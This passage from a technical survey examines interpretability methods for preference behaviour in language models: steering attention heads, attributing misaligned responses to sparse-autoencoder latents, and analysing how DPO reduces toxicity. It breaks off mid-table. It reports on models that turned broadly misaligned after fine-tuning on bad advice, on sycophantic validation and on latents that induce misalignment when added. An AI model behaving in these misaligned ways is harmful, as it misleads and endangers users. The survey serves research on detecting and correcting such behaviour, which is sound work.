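The average of 0.40 includes many settings that were too weak to change the behavior or so strong that they damaged the text. With well-chosen settings, steering no more than 5% of heads achieved at least 80% success in every case except refusal in SOLAR.

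Attribution patching did as well as exact patching with a fraction of the compute. This is encouraging for long responses, because nearly all direct checks of the gradient estimate use single-token scores. The evidence is indirect, since two different sets of heads could steer equally well. It is most convincing for verse in SOLAR with difference-in-means steering, where both methods scored 0.46 and random heads scored 0.13. If the estimates had been mostly noise, attribution patching should have scored about as low as random heads.

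Knockouts did no better than random heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had reported in the abstract of their July 2025 workshop paper that all three variants consistently beat both baselines. They called the method contrastive causal mediation in that paper.

GCM's lead over probes depends heavily on the steering method. There are nine combinations of model and task for each method. At least one GCM variant was significantly better than probes in eight of the nine with difference-in-means steering, five with mean steering and three with ReFT. Against random heads, the same was true in nine, nine and five combinations, respectively. ReFT learns its own edit from examples of the wanted responses, which probably makes up for a poor choice of heads.

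Probes had the highest average outright in five of the 27 rows of the full results. For SOLAR's verse task with mean steering, probes reached 0.33, while exact patching reached 0.13. A head's effect on the margin is therefore not a general measure of how well it can be steered.

The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat each of the 120 settings as a separate observation even though the settings share the same model, the same 50 prompts and the same few rankings of heads. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, therefore provide little evidence about whether GCM would outperform the other methods on a new model or task.

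The probes may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers joined each prompt to its response, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a classifier per head to tell the two behaviors apart. At the last token, a head can draw on 128 tokens of verse or prose, so a classifier could easily succeed even on heads with no role in choosing between them. Fifty pairs give 100 texts, and holding out one in five leaves 20 for measuring accuracy. With only 21 possible accuracy values, many heads probably tied. A probe trained on head outputs from the prompt, where the steering takes place, might have been a stronger baseline.

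### When the choice of heads matters little

On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for a 100% success rate. This is most likely because information about whether the user loves or hates the poem is spread so widely that steering almost any small group of heads can change the reply.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of different forms of sycophancy, disabled heads in six layers of a model and found that the ten most influential together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of the full layers. Some of the important heads could also substitute for one another. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads. GCM scores heads one at a time, so its top 3% may be just one of many sets that would work.

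Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also steered all the heads at once, without scaling up the vector (a factor of 1). In some models and tasks, this gave about as much control as steering the selected heads, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. It reduced accuracy very little on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while the GCM variants that found the smallest sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses. Stronger steering is a likely reason for those losses. With difference-in-means steering, the best settings for small sets multiplied the vector by 6 to 10, which may take those heads far outside their normal range.

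So choosing which heads to steer is not always necessary for control, and it doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. It mattered more for verse, where most settings failed unless the researchers steered the right few heads. They suggest it may also matter when steering several concepts at once, but they did not test this.

All these success rates come from the same 50 prompts that the researchers used to rank the heads and build the steering vectors. They then tested the best settings on other datasets, with 100 prompts and three random seeds for each task. Success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model.

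The low figure for sycophancy might reflect the judge or the steering vectors as much as the choice of heads. The new prompts come from people who describe themselves as experts and state an opinion, and the original benchmark tests whether the model agrees. Asking the judge whether a reply "points out more flaws" makes less sense for these prompts than for a haiku. The method also computes a separate steering vector for each token position and applies it at the same position in the new prompt. In the haiku prompts, the words "love" and "hate" always appear in the same sentence, but the same position in another prompt may hold an unrelated word.

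### Probes in other studies of steering

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* provides stronger evidence for probes but leaves the value of selecting heads uncertain. It studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream detected this behavior with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream raised the model's accuracy after the user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%. Steering the attention heads whose probes performed best raised it to 53.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the heads raised accuracy from 37.2% to 49.3%, while steering the residual stream raised it only to 39.0%.

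The control was a random direction in the chosen heads, which gave 42.7% in Gemma and 39.0% in Llama. This shows that the direction matters, but not that the chosen heads are better than others. *ChainSearch* (2026) compared chosen heads with random ones on a synthetic reasoning task. Choosing heads by how well their activations separated correct from incorrect reasoning had no consistent advantage on 512 test problems. Good directions may be harder to find for correct reasoning than for sycophancy, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit for sycophancy.

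A probe can also serve as a first filter. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy on 140 pairs per behavior, then tests the top 24 for sycophancy and the top 48 for hallucination, keeping only those whose removal lowers the behavior score. This second step discards heads that carry information without affecting the behavior, but it can't recover heads that the probe missed. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the head most specific to sycophancy did not stand out in its attention patterns, and the researchers found it only by disabling heads.

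*REAL* (2025) describes a different method, LoFiT, which trains a scaling factor for every head on preference data and treats the heads with large factors as relevant.

### Heads that favor the wrong instruction

Some long responses can be analyzed through their first token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between a system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions, and a user's message. For example, the system message might require English while the user asks for French. The model is supposed to follow the system message. If its most likely first token is "Je", it is about to follow the user instead.

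They used direct logit attribution, which multiplies what a head adds to the residual stream by the output direction for one token to get the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could split this contribution into a part from the system's instruction and a part from the user's. They selected heads where the user's part exceeded the system's by more than a small threshold. In those heads, they multiplied the stored vectors for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's by 0.25.

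Direct attribution ignores how later layers respond to a head. To check whether this matters, they also ranked heads by gradient times activation, which accounts for later layers to first order. Unlike attribution patching, this method uses the activation itself rather than its change between two prompts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four prompt types.

| Heads edited | Followed the system message (%) | Repetitive output (%) |
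|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | Not given |
| Selected by direct attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| A random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| Those that direct attribution did not select | 9.8 | 0.38 |

The simpler ranking worked as well as the other. Editing all the heads was slightly more effective but produced repetitive output 14 times as often, though still rarely. Selecting heads reduced a side effect here, unlike in the MMLU results for GCM.

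The selection rule partly explains why the unselected heads failed. It measures each head's contribution to the token that the model was about to produce, which usually breaks the system's instruction. Suppose an unselected head adds 0.5 to that token's logit from the system's text and 0.2 from the user's. The edit raises its total contribution from 0.7 to 1.8, which makes the wrong token more likely. In a selected head with −0.2 from the system's text and 0.5 from the user's, the edit lowers the total from 0.3 to about −0.58. The rule therefore tends to pick heads in which this edit helps. Changing the first token was not enough to succeed, though, because the benchmark checks the complete response.

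The result also applies more to groups of heads than to individual heads, because several heads in models like Llama share the same stored vectors, so selecting one head changes the input to its whole group. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form a stable mechanism.

### Heads tied to a user's tastes

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that adapt a model's writing to a particular user. They gave the model a profile of the user and a task, such as writing a headline, and measured how well it predicted text the user had actually written. They then disabled one head at a time:

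score = loss with the head disabled − loss of the full model

The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the user's text, so a high score means that the model predicts the text worse without that head. This loss covers a whole response, but it doesn't subtract the loss on a dispreferred response. A head that helps with grammar or with reading the article would therefore also score highly, even if it doesn't use the user's profile.

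To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues run it with and without the top heads and exaggerate the difference:

new logits = (1 + γ) × full logits − γ × logits without the heads

If a token has a logit of 5 in the full model and 4 without the heads, setting γ to 1 raises the logit to 6. Compared with three other methods that contrast logits, this method usually produced better headlines but worse scholarly titles, which scored lower in all three models on every measure of overlap with the reference text. Human annotators compared it with one of those methods on 100 headlines. They preferred it in 40% of cases and the other method in 34%, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 rated it 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for matching the user's preferences. The gain in relevance was larger, at 0.48 points, which would be surprising if the heads mainly carried personal taste.

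The top heads for different users overlapped little. If the score found only general-purpose heads, every user should have roughly the same ones, so the small overlap is evidence against that explanation. But the lists could also differ because the scores are noisy, as the headline dataset averages about 12 examples per user. If lists from two random halves of one user's texts differed as much as lists from two separate users, noise would be the better explanation.

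Adding a dispreferred response would make the score more specific. For the same article and user profile, a researcher could pair the user's own headline with one written by somebody else and measure how disabling each head changes the margin between them. The effects of heads that only help the model understand the article or write grammatical headlines should largely cancel out.

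## Finding sparse autoencoder latents behind misaligned responses

A ranking of attention heads gives little idea of what each head does. SAE latents are easier to interpret, because researchers can look up the texts that activate a latent and the words it promotes. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, which uses pairs of long responses to rank latents by how much they contribute to misaligned behavior. The researchers were trying to fix two problems with an earlier OpenAI method.

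That method compares a model before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain. They measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million latents had risen, then steered with each of the 1,000 that had risen most to see which changed the model's behavior.

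The steering step is necessary because a latent can become more active without causing the misbehavior. For example, training on bad health advice might activate latents for medical vocabulary. The ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by activation increase, so none of the nine latents with the largest increases were among them. The method would also miss any latent with a strong effect that ranked below 1,000th.

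The other problem is that a suitable second model may not exist. A developer may have only the model that sometimes misbehaves, or may also have an earlier version that differs from it in too many ways for the comparison to be informative.

### From a loss to a margin

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score needs only one model. Let L be the model's loss on a response C to a given prompt, defined as the negative log-probability of C. Let aₜ be the activation vector in a middle layer at prompt token t, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and dᵢ the direction of latent i. If replacing the part of aₜ along dᵢ with the corresponding part of ā would raise L, the latent was making C more likely.

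The method estimates this effect with attribution patching:

δᵢ,ₜ(C) = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to aₜ. The researchers average this over the tokens of the prompt, do the same for a second response C′ without the behavior, and subtract the second result from the first. They then average the differences over many pairs.

Suppose the activation along a latent's direction is 3 at one token and 1 on average. The gradient of the loss along that direction is −0.2 for the misaligned response and 0.1 for the aligned one. The attributions are then 0.4 and −0.2, a difference of 0.6.

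This difference is also an attribution to the preference margin. A transformer's activations at the prompt tokens depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical whichever response follows. The activation term is therefore the same in both attributions, and only the gradients differ:

δᵢ,ₜ(C) − δᵢ,ₜ(C′) = −((gₜ − gₜ′) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Let m = log p(C) − log p(C′), with the misaligned response in the role of the preferred one. Each loss is a negative log-probability, so gₜ − gₜ′ is minus the gradient of m, which gives

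δᵢ,ₜ(C) − δᵢ,ₜ(C′) = (∇m · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

In the example, the gradient of the margin is 0.3 and the activation is 2 above average, so their product is again 0.6. The score estimates how far the margin would fall if the latent's direction returned to its average value. If the loss is averaged over the response's tokens instead of summed, the same algebra holds for the length-normalized margin. The researchers don't specify in the post whether they used the sum or the average.

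The identity fails on response tokens because the two responses contain different text, so they have no common activation term to factor out. Suppose a latent responds to angry words, and the gradient of the loss along its direction is −0.2 in both responses. If the latent's activation is 3 above average in the misaligned response and average in the aligned one, the attributions are 0.6 and 0. The latent gets a high score because the misaligned response already contains angry words, regardless of what made the model start writing them. On a prompt token, equal gradients would give a difference in attribution of zero.

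The formula multiplies two signed numbers, so a latent also gets a positive score if it opposes the misaligned response and is less active than usual. Suppressing such a latent further would make the misbehavior worse. The formula also uses the activation's projection onto dᵢ instead of the autoencoder's encoder. The two million directions overlap because the space has far fewer dimensions, so this projection can be well above average even when the latent itself is inactive.

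### Results in two models

The first model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts that could lead to either misaligned or aligned responses, and sampled 35 pairs from the model. They then took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference.

For each latent, they found the vocabulary words whose output vectors were most similar to its direction. The first latent was close to "outrage", the second to "murdering" and the fourth to "fraudulent". Others in the top 15 were close to "hypocrisy", "hacker", "satan" and "immoral".

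The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, the researchers sampled 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate responses and again took the top 100 latents.

To check the rankings, they subtracted each latent's direction in the misaligned model and had GPT-5 grade the new responses to see whether the behavior became rarer. They also added each direction in a separate, aligned model to see whether the behavior appeared. Many of the top latents could steer the models away from the behavior or toward it, judged against the typical effects of random latents. This test measures newly written text, unlike the token-removal test in GrAInS.

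In both cases, they also took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. Fewer of these could steer the behavior in either direction, and their average effect was smaller.

The two rankings in this comparison differ in two ways, since one uses gradients within a single model and the other uses activations from two models. A single model's activations could not provide a ranking on the prompt tokens, because they are identical whichever response follows.

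Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make a fairer comparison in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They studied four smaller models on tasks with short answers, such as naming the language of a country. They used different methods to choose sets of up to ten latents, zeroed those latents on new prompts, and measured the change in the answer's log-probability. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and a larger effect than sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24. Attribution had a built-in advantage because it picked latents by their estimated effect under this same intervention, so the result mainly shows that the estimates carry over to new prompts.

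Activation differences can still work as a first filter if a causal test follows. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) started with latents that had changed during misaligning fine-tuning, then kept those that could both induce misalignment in the original Llama-3.1-8B model and repair it in the fine-tuned one. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving those latents in the harmful direction. At one penalty strength, this reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six types of training data. With much longer training, however, misalignment could return, apparently through other features or layers, so the chosen latents were an important cause of the behavior but probably not the only one.

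### What could cause a response and what did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attributions from gradients. A large gradient means that activating a latent more strongly could make the response more likely. A large attribution also requires the latent's activation on the actual prompt to differ from its average.

Suppose latent A has a margin gradient of 0.5 and is at its average activation, while latent B has a gradient of 0.1 and is 4 above its average. Ranking by gradient puts A first, but ranking by attribution puts B first, because the attributions are 0 for A and 0.4 for B. A may be better for steering the model toward the response, but B better explains why the model favored it on this prompt.

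By this reasoning, steering an aligned model by adding a latent shows only that the latent can cause misaligned responses. Suppressing the latent in the misaligned model comes closer to showing whether it contributed to that model's responses, although subtracting a fixed amount can push its activation well below average.

The two tests can disagree. OpenAI's companion post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Reactivating some of them made misaligned models behave well again, but suppressing many of those latents in the original model produced little misalignment. The most effective latent seemed to represent the model's usual assistant persona. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

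Gradients also predict the effects of strong steering poorly. The companion post used a steering vector 0.4 times as long as a typical residual-stream activation. Guo and colleagues tested how well the gradient along each latent's direction identified which latent in a preselected group had the largest steering effect per unit of change. With steps of one standard deviation, the gradient identified the right latent in all 28 combinations of model and task. With steps equal to the latent's highest observed activation, it was right in 16, and with steps five times that size, it was right in 5. Random choice would be right in about 3.

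A latent can also be very active without having much effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents which respond to particular words rarely promote those words. One latent in Gemma-2 responded to the word "primary". Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school".

They then amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and kept only those that clearly promoted their associated words. This selection raised the score on a public steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The test may not suit the middle layers that OpenAI used, where most latents neither responded to their associated words nor promoted them directly.

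Attribution should also be computed on the output whose causes we want to find. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) trained a small classifier on GPT-2's latents and used three attribution methods to explain its sentiment predictions. The methods' rankings of the latents correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only at about 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each latent's effect on GPT-2's own output. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found causes. The OpenAI score avoids one likely source of this mismatch because it uses the gradient of the model's own loss, not a separate classifier's output.

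### Why the responses should come from the model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest using on-policy responses, which the model itself generated, instead of text written by another model or a researcher. They argue tentatively that if attribution is supposed to identify what caused a response, the model should have produced that response. They do not compare the two kinds of text experimentally.

Another reason is that surprising tokens tend to contribute most to the gradient of the loss. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. In text the model didn't write, many tokens may be surprising because of spelling, formatting or favorite phrases that have nothing to do with the behavior. If a human wrote the aligned response and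 the model wrote the misaligned one, the top latents might just be those that distinguish the two writers.

On-policy pairs are harder to collect when the behavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 10,000, finding one example takes 10,000 samples on average. A researcher could write the misaligned response instead, but the attribution would then show which latents support that text, not what causes the model's real failures.

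Two responses sampled from the same model can also differ in more than the behavior. The misaligned one may be angrier, more emphatic or more dramatic than the aligned one, and the margin includes all of those differences.

### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases. Adding it to an aligned model also had a stronger effect than adding any other latent they compared, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering.

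The words closest to the latent's direction included "outrage", "EVERYTHING", "screaming", "utterly" and "evil". The web texts that activated it most were long political arguments and emotional public commentary. When the researchers steered with it, GPT-5 described the output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", so they called it the "provocative" feature.

One explanation is that the two behaviors share a cause. Before they misbehave, both models might enter a similar internal state in which they treat an extreme claim or an unreserved endorsement of the user as a suitable reply. The attribution scores partly support this, because a latent that could produce extreme text but stayed at its average activation on these prompts would have scored zero.

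The other explanation is that the latent makes text more extreme in general. If misaligned responses are usually more dramatic than aligned ones, and undesirable validation is more effusive than a measured reply, a latent for dramatic language would favor the undesirable response in both sets of pairs. Adding a large amount of this latent to an aligned model could produce text that a judge rates as misaligned or too validating, even if calmer forms of the same behaviors have other causes.

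Other work makes this explanation plausible. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues used preference data to choose latents for steering and found that style and text organization dominated the resulting directions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering with one latent can disturb unrelated behaviors.

The two behaviors may also be too broad to have a single cause. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the main direction for sycophantic praise was nearly orthogonal to the one for sycophantic agreement. Undesirable validation could involve either. Wang and colleagues found that their strongest latent for misalignment increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A sarcasm latent in their study did increase factual errors, and a single overall score would hide such differences.

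The name "provocative" isn't enough to settle the question either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Gemma-2-2B whose most activating texts suggested it represented an AI's disclaimers about itself. At one steering strength, the model spoke in a coherent "we" voice instead of giving disclaimers. A label based on the most activating texts, or on output at one steering strength, may therefore describe only part of what a latent does.

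To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary tone and behavior independently. For the same prompts, they would sample many responses from the misaligned model and sort them into four groups: calm and misaligned, dramatic and misaligned, calm and aligned, and dramatic and aligned. They would do the same for validation. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Test | Shared cause | General lever for extreme text |
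|---|---|---|
| Rank the latents on pairs in which both responses are calm | The latent stays near the top | The latent drops |
| Rank the latents on pairs of aligned responses, one dramatic and one calm | The latent need not rank highly | The latent is near the top |
| Hold the latent at its average in the misaligned models | Calm harmful advice and calm validation become rarer | The text becomes calmer, but these remain about as common |
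| Add the latent while the model writes a recipe | The tone need not change much | The recipe becomes dramatic |

The third test is the most informative because it removes the latent's contribution in the models that misbehave. Judges would have to rate the behavior separately from the tone, or a calmer version of the same bad advice might pass as an improvement. The last test needs a comparison with random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount, since any strong enough intervention can make a recipe worse.

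The result could also be mixed. A dramatic opening might make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief later in the same reply. Holding the latent at its average would then reduce undesirable validation overall without affecting the calm cases. Dramatic language would be a cause of some failures, and developers would need to look for other latents to explain the rest.

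## What preference training changes inside a model

The parts of a model that score highest on preference pairs can be very different from the parts that preference training changed.

In a toy model that criticizes weak haiku, neuron A, in an early layer, activates when the poem has a flaw. Head B, in a later layer, multiplies A's activation by 4 to produce the margin. Before training, A's activation is 1, so the margin is 4. Training changes A's weights but not B's, raising A's activation to 1.5 and the margin to 6.

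In the trained model, A and B get the same score, since the gradient times the activation is 4 × 1.5 = 6 for A and 1 × 6 = 6 for B's output. Comparing activations before and after training would also pick out both, since B's output has grown from 4 to 6. But B only passes on a change made earlier in the network.

A component can also contribute to the behavior without changing during training. If another neuron adds 3 to the margin both before and after training, it scores well on the pair but explains none of the improvement. Training can also alter parts that have little to do with the behavior, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in other ways.

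### How DPO reduces toxicity

Researchers have studied this question most closely for toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity of the model's text on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305 on a 0-to-1 scale.

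They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, and toxicity fell to 0.208. Yet the weights had barely moved. All of them, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. The toxic neurons had simply become less active. A neuron's activation is

activation = f(x · k)

where x is the residual stream, k is the neuron's input vector and f is the activation function. Since k hardly changed, the drop has to come mainly from x. Suppose x · k was 1.2, and many small changes in earlier layers shift x so that the product falls by 1.5. The neuron's input is then −0.3 and its activation is close to zero, although its own weights are the same as before. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and learns an offset, spread over many layers, that bypasses them.

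Two papers from 2024 found that turning down toxic neurons accounts for only part of DPO's effect. Later that year, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* tested this by disabling the most toxic neurons and patching activations. It attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons becoming less active, measured by how much the neurons' outputs pointed along a toxicity probe. *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), also using a probe, put the share at 4.9%.

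In the newest version of this work, published in November 2025, Yang and colleagues measure the toxicity of text generated by four models. They took the 256 neurons most similar to the probe and, in the original model, set each one to its average activation after DPO. They did the same for four much larger groups of neurons. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO | Toxic neurons' share of DPO's reduction |
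|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The original account explains the most in GPT-2 medium, the model it came from, but even there it explains less than a quarter of the effect. The fraction explained also depends on which neurons count as toxic. When the researchers kept only neurons whose output vectors were close to recognizably toxic words, Mistral had 14 of them, and they accounted for 0.6% of the effect.

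The rest of the reduction comes from small shifts in a great many neurons. For each one, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less it wrote along the probe's direction after DPO:

reduction = (activation before × v before − activation after × v after) · probe direction

Here v is the neuron's output vector. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less toxicity after training, and the others wrote more, so the improvement is what remains after a lot of cancellation. The researchers sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups:

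| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Shift during DPO | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Down | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Down | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Up | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Up | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The activation functions in these models let small negative values through, so a neuron that points away from toxicity adds a little toxicity when its activation is −0.10. Raising the activation to −0.06 reduces the amount it adds.

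The shifts in the third column follow from how the researchers chose the neurons. Because v hardly changes, a neuron that points toward toxicity can write less of it only if its activation falls, and a neuron that points away only if its activation rises. The four groups include every neuron that wrote less toxicity, which is more than half of all MLP neurons. Patching all four groups at once shows that the effect is widely spread, but it doesn't narrow down where the effect comes from. In two models the patch reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted the wrong way. Patching the omitted neurons made the text more toxic, so the benefit does not come merely from holding half the network at average values.

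The results for Llama show that such effects are hard to divide among groups of neurons. Patching the first group, about 61,000 neurons, lowered toxicity only to 0.488, the same as patching the 256 toxic neurons. Adding the fourth group, then the second, then the third lowered it to 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. The groups are almost equal in size, but each step was larger than the one before. A group's apparent importance may therefore depend on which neurons are already patched.

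Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without using any activations from the trained model. They shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. These small shifts were enough to match or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, but they reduced language quality, measured by overlap with real Wikipedia text, more than DPO did. In Llama, the overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

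All of this relies on one toxicity direction per model. When the researchers used three directions in GPT-2 medium, most neurons no longer fit into a single group, because they pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. The training data may also make a single direction look more important than it is, because Lee and colleagues used their probe to guide the writing of the toxic continuations, and the later study used pairs made the same way.

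### Does DPO add a single direction?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that DPO works like a steering vector, moving the model's hidden states in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt.

Their derivation begins with a single token. Let h be the final hidden state and e(y) the output vector for token y, so that the logit of y is h · e(y). The normalizer cancels when we compare two tokens at the same position, which leaves

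log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = h · v, where v = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)

The gradient of this gap with respect to h is v. The DPO gradient is a negative multiple of the margin's gradient, so lowering the loss means moving h along v. For a given pair of tokens, v is the same on every prompt.

Jafari and colleagues point out in *MetaSteer*, from September 2026, that for longer responses the identity is exact only where the two responses first diverge. In the haiku example, that is the choice between "vague" and "lovely". At later positions, the gradient for a token y in the preferred response is

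∇ log p(y) = e(y) − ē

where ē is the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This direction depends on the token and on what else the model considered likely, so it changes from word to word.

They also note that the identity does not imply a common direction across examples. One pair might contrast "vague" with "lovely" and another "Sorry" with "Sure". Each pair has its own v, and the algebra does not require the two to be similar.

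The derivation also differs from actual training because DPO updates weights, not hidden states. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the weights, a small step of gradient descent on one token pair changes h in proportion to J Jᵀ v. To first order, this change cannot lower the logit gap between the two tokens, but it need not be parallel to v. Whether DPO produces one shared direction is therefore an empirical question.

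Raina and colleagues looked for such a direction by training LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each new prompt, they measured the shift in the final hidden state by subtracting the original model's state from the trained model's. They averaged these shifts across prompts to get a vector v*. Most of the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v*. When they broke the shifts down into independent directions, the second was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first.

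They then tested the direction by adding and subtracting it:

- Starting from the original model, they added λv to the hidden state. As λ rose, an AI judge rated the responses as better aligned and toxicity fell. Beyond a moderate strength, the text drifted away from the reference answers.
- Starting from the DPO model, they subtracted λv*. The alignment scores fell steadily, and at λ of about 1 the model behaved almost as it had before training.

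The subtraction test confirms that the shifts resemble one another, but it can't show that DPO acts through a single mechanism. A shift with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to v* has only about a third of its length in other directions. Because the output depends directly on the final hidden state, removing the average shift from that state should bring back something close to the original output, wherever in the network the shift arose.

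The two tests also use different vectors. The theory is about v, the difference between two output vectors, while v* is a measured average. The paper treats them as nearly interchangeable without reporting the angle between them. A shared shift could also come from style, because if DPO teaches a model to open most replies in a similar way, the final hidden states at the start of a reply will move in a similar direction.

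The toxicity results are compatible with DPO producing one main direction. The residual stream is a sum, so 200,000 neurons could each add a tiny amount along that direction while their other contributions cancel. A researcher could then steer the model with one vector but find no short list of neurons responsible for the change.

Preference training can also produce effects that vary with the prompt. Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train small additions to the weights that compute attention. The additions stay fixed after training, but they change how strongly tokens attend to one another, so their effect on the hidden state depends on the text. The average effect was close to an ordinary steering vector for only some concepts.

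### Moving activations from a tuned model into its base

Activation patching can also compare a model before and after tuning. The researcher runs both versions on the same text and copies an activation from the tuned model into the base model. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this one layer at a time with Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, and measured the change in the preference margin on 80 pairs from Anthropic's data.

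The effect was largest in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, and small in the early and late layers. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one changed little, and replacing activations with random noise had almost no effect on the margin. Four principal components of the tuned activations at layer 9 reproduced the whole effect of patching that layer. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized in the middle layers.

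That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a layer's hidden states are the full residual stream, copying them at the last layer gives the base model nearly everything the tuned model has computed, so its margin should be close to the tuned model's. A small effect at the last layer would therefore mean that tuning hardly raised the margin on these pairs. In that case, a much larger effect at the middle layers could not measure what tuning did. It might instead arise because the base model's later layers respond unusually to activations from another model.

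The size of the effect raises the same doubt, because an average of about 160 units of log-probability at layer 9 is a lot to attribute to tuning. Copying activations from the preferred response raised the margin, and copying them from the dispreferred response lowered it. This could happen just because activations recorded on a response carry information about its words.

Chaudhury also used a regression to predict each pair's gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury presents as confirmation. But the coefficient was −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain.

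Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one pair of small models and a small sample of one dataset. The study also doesn't isolate preference training. The paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, although a figure labels it a DPO model.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Even a flawless version of that experiment would not show which weights changed. In the toy model, copying head B's trained output into the original model raises the margin from 4 to 6, although training never touched B. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying a component's weights and letting the base model compute everything else. The two kinds of patch then give different answers for B:

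| What we copy into the original toy model | Margin |
|---|---|
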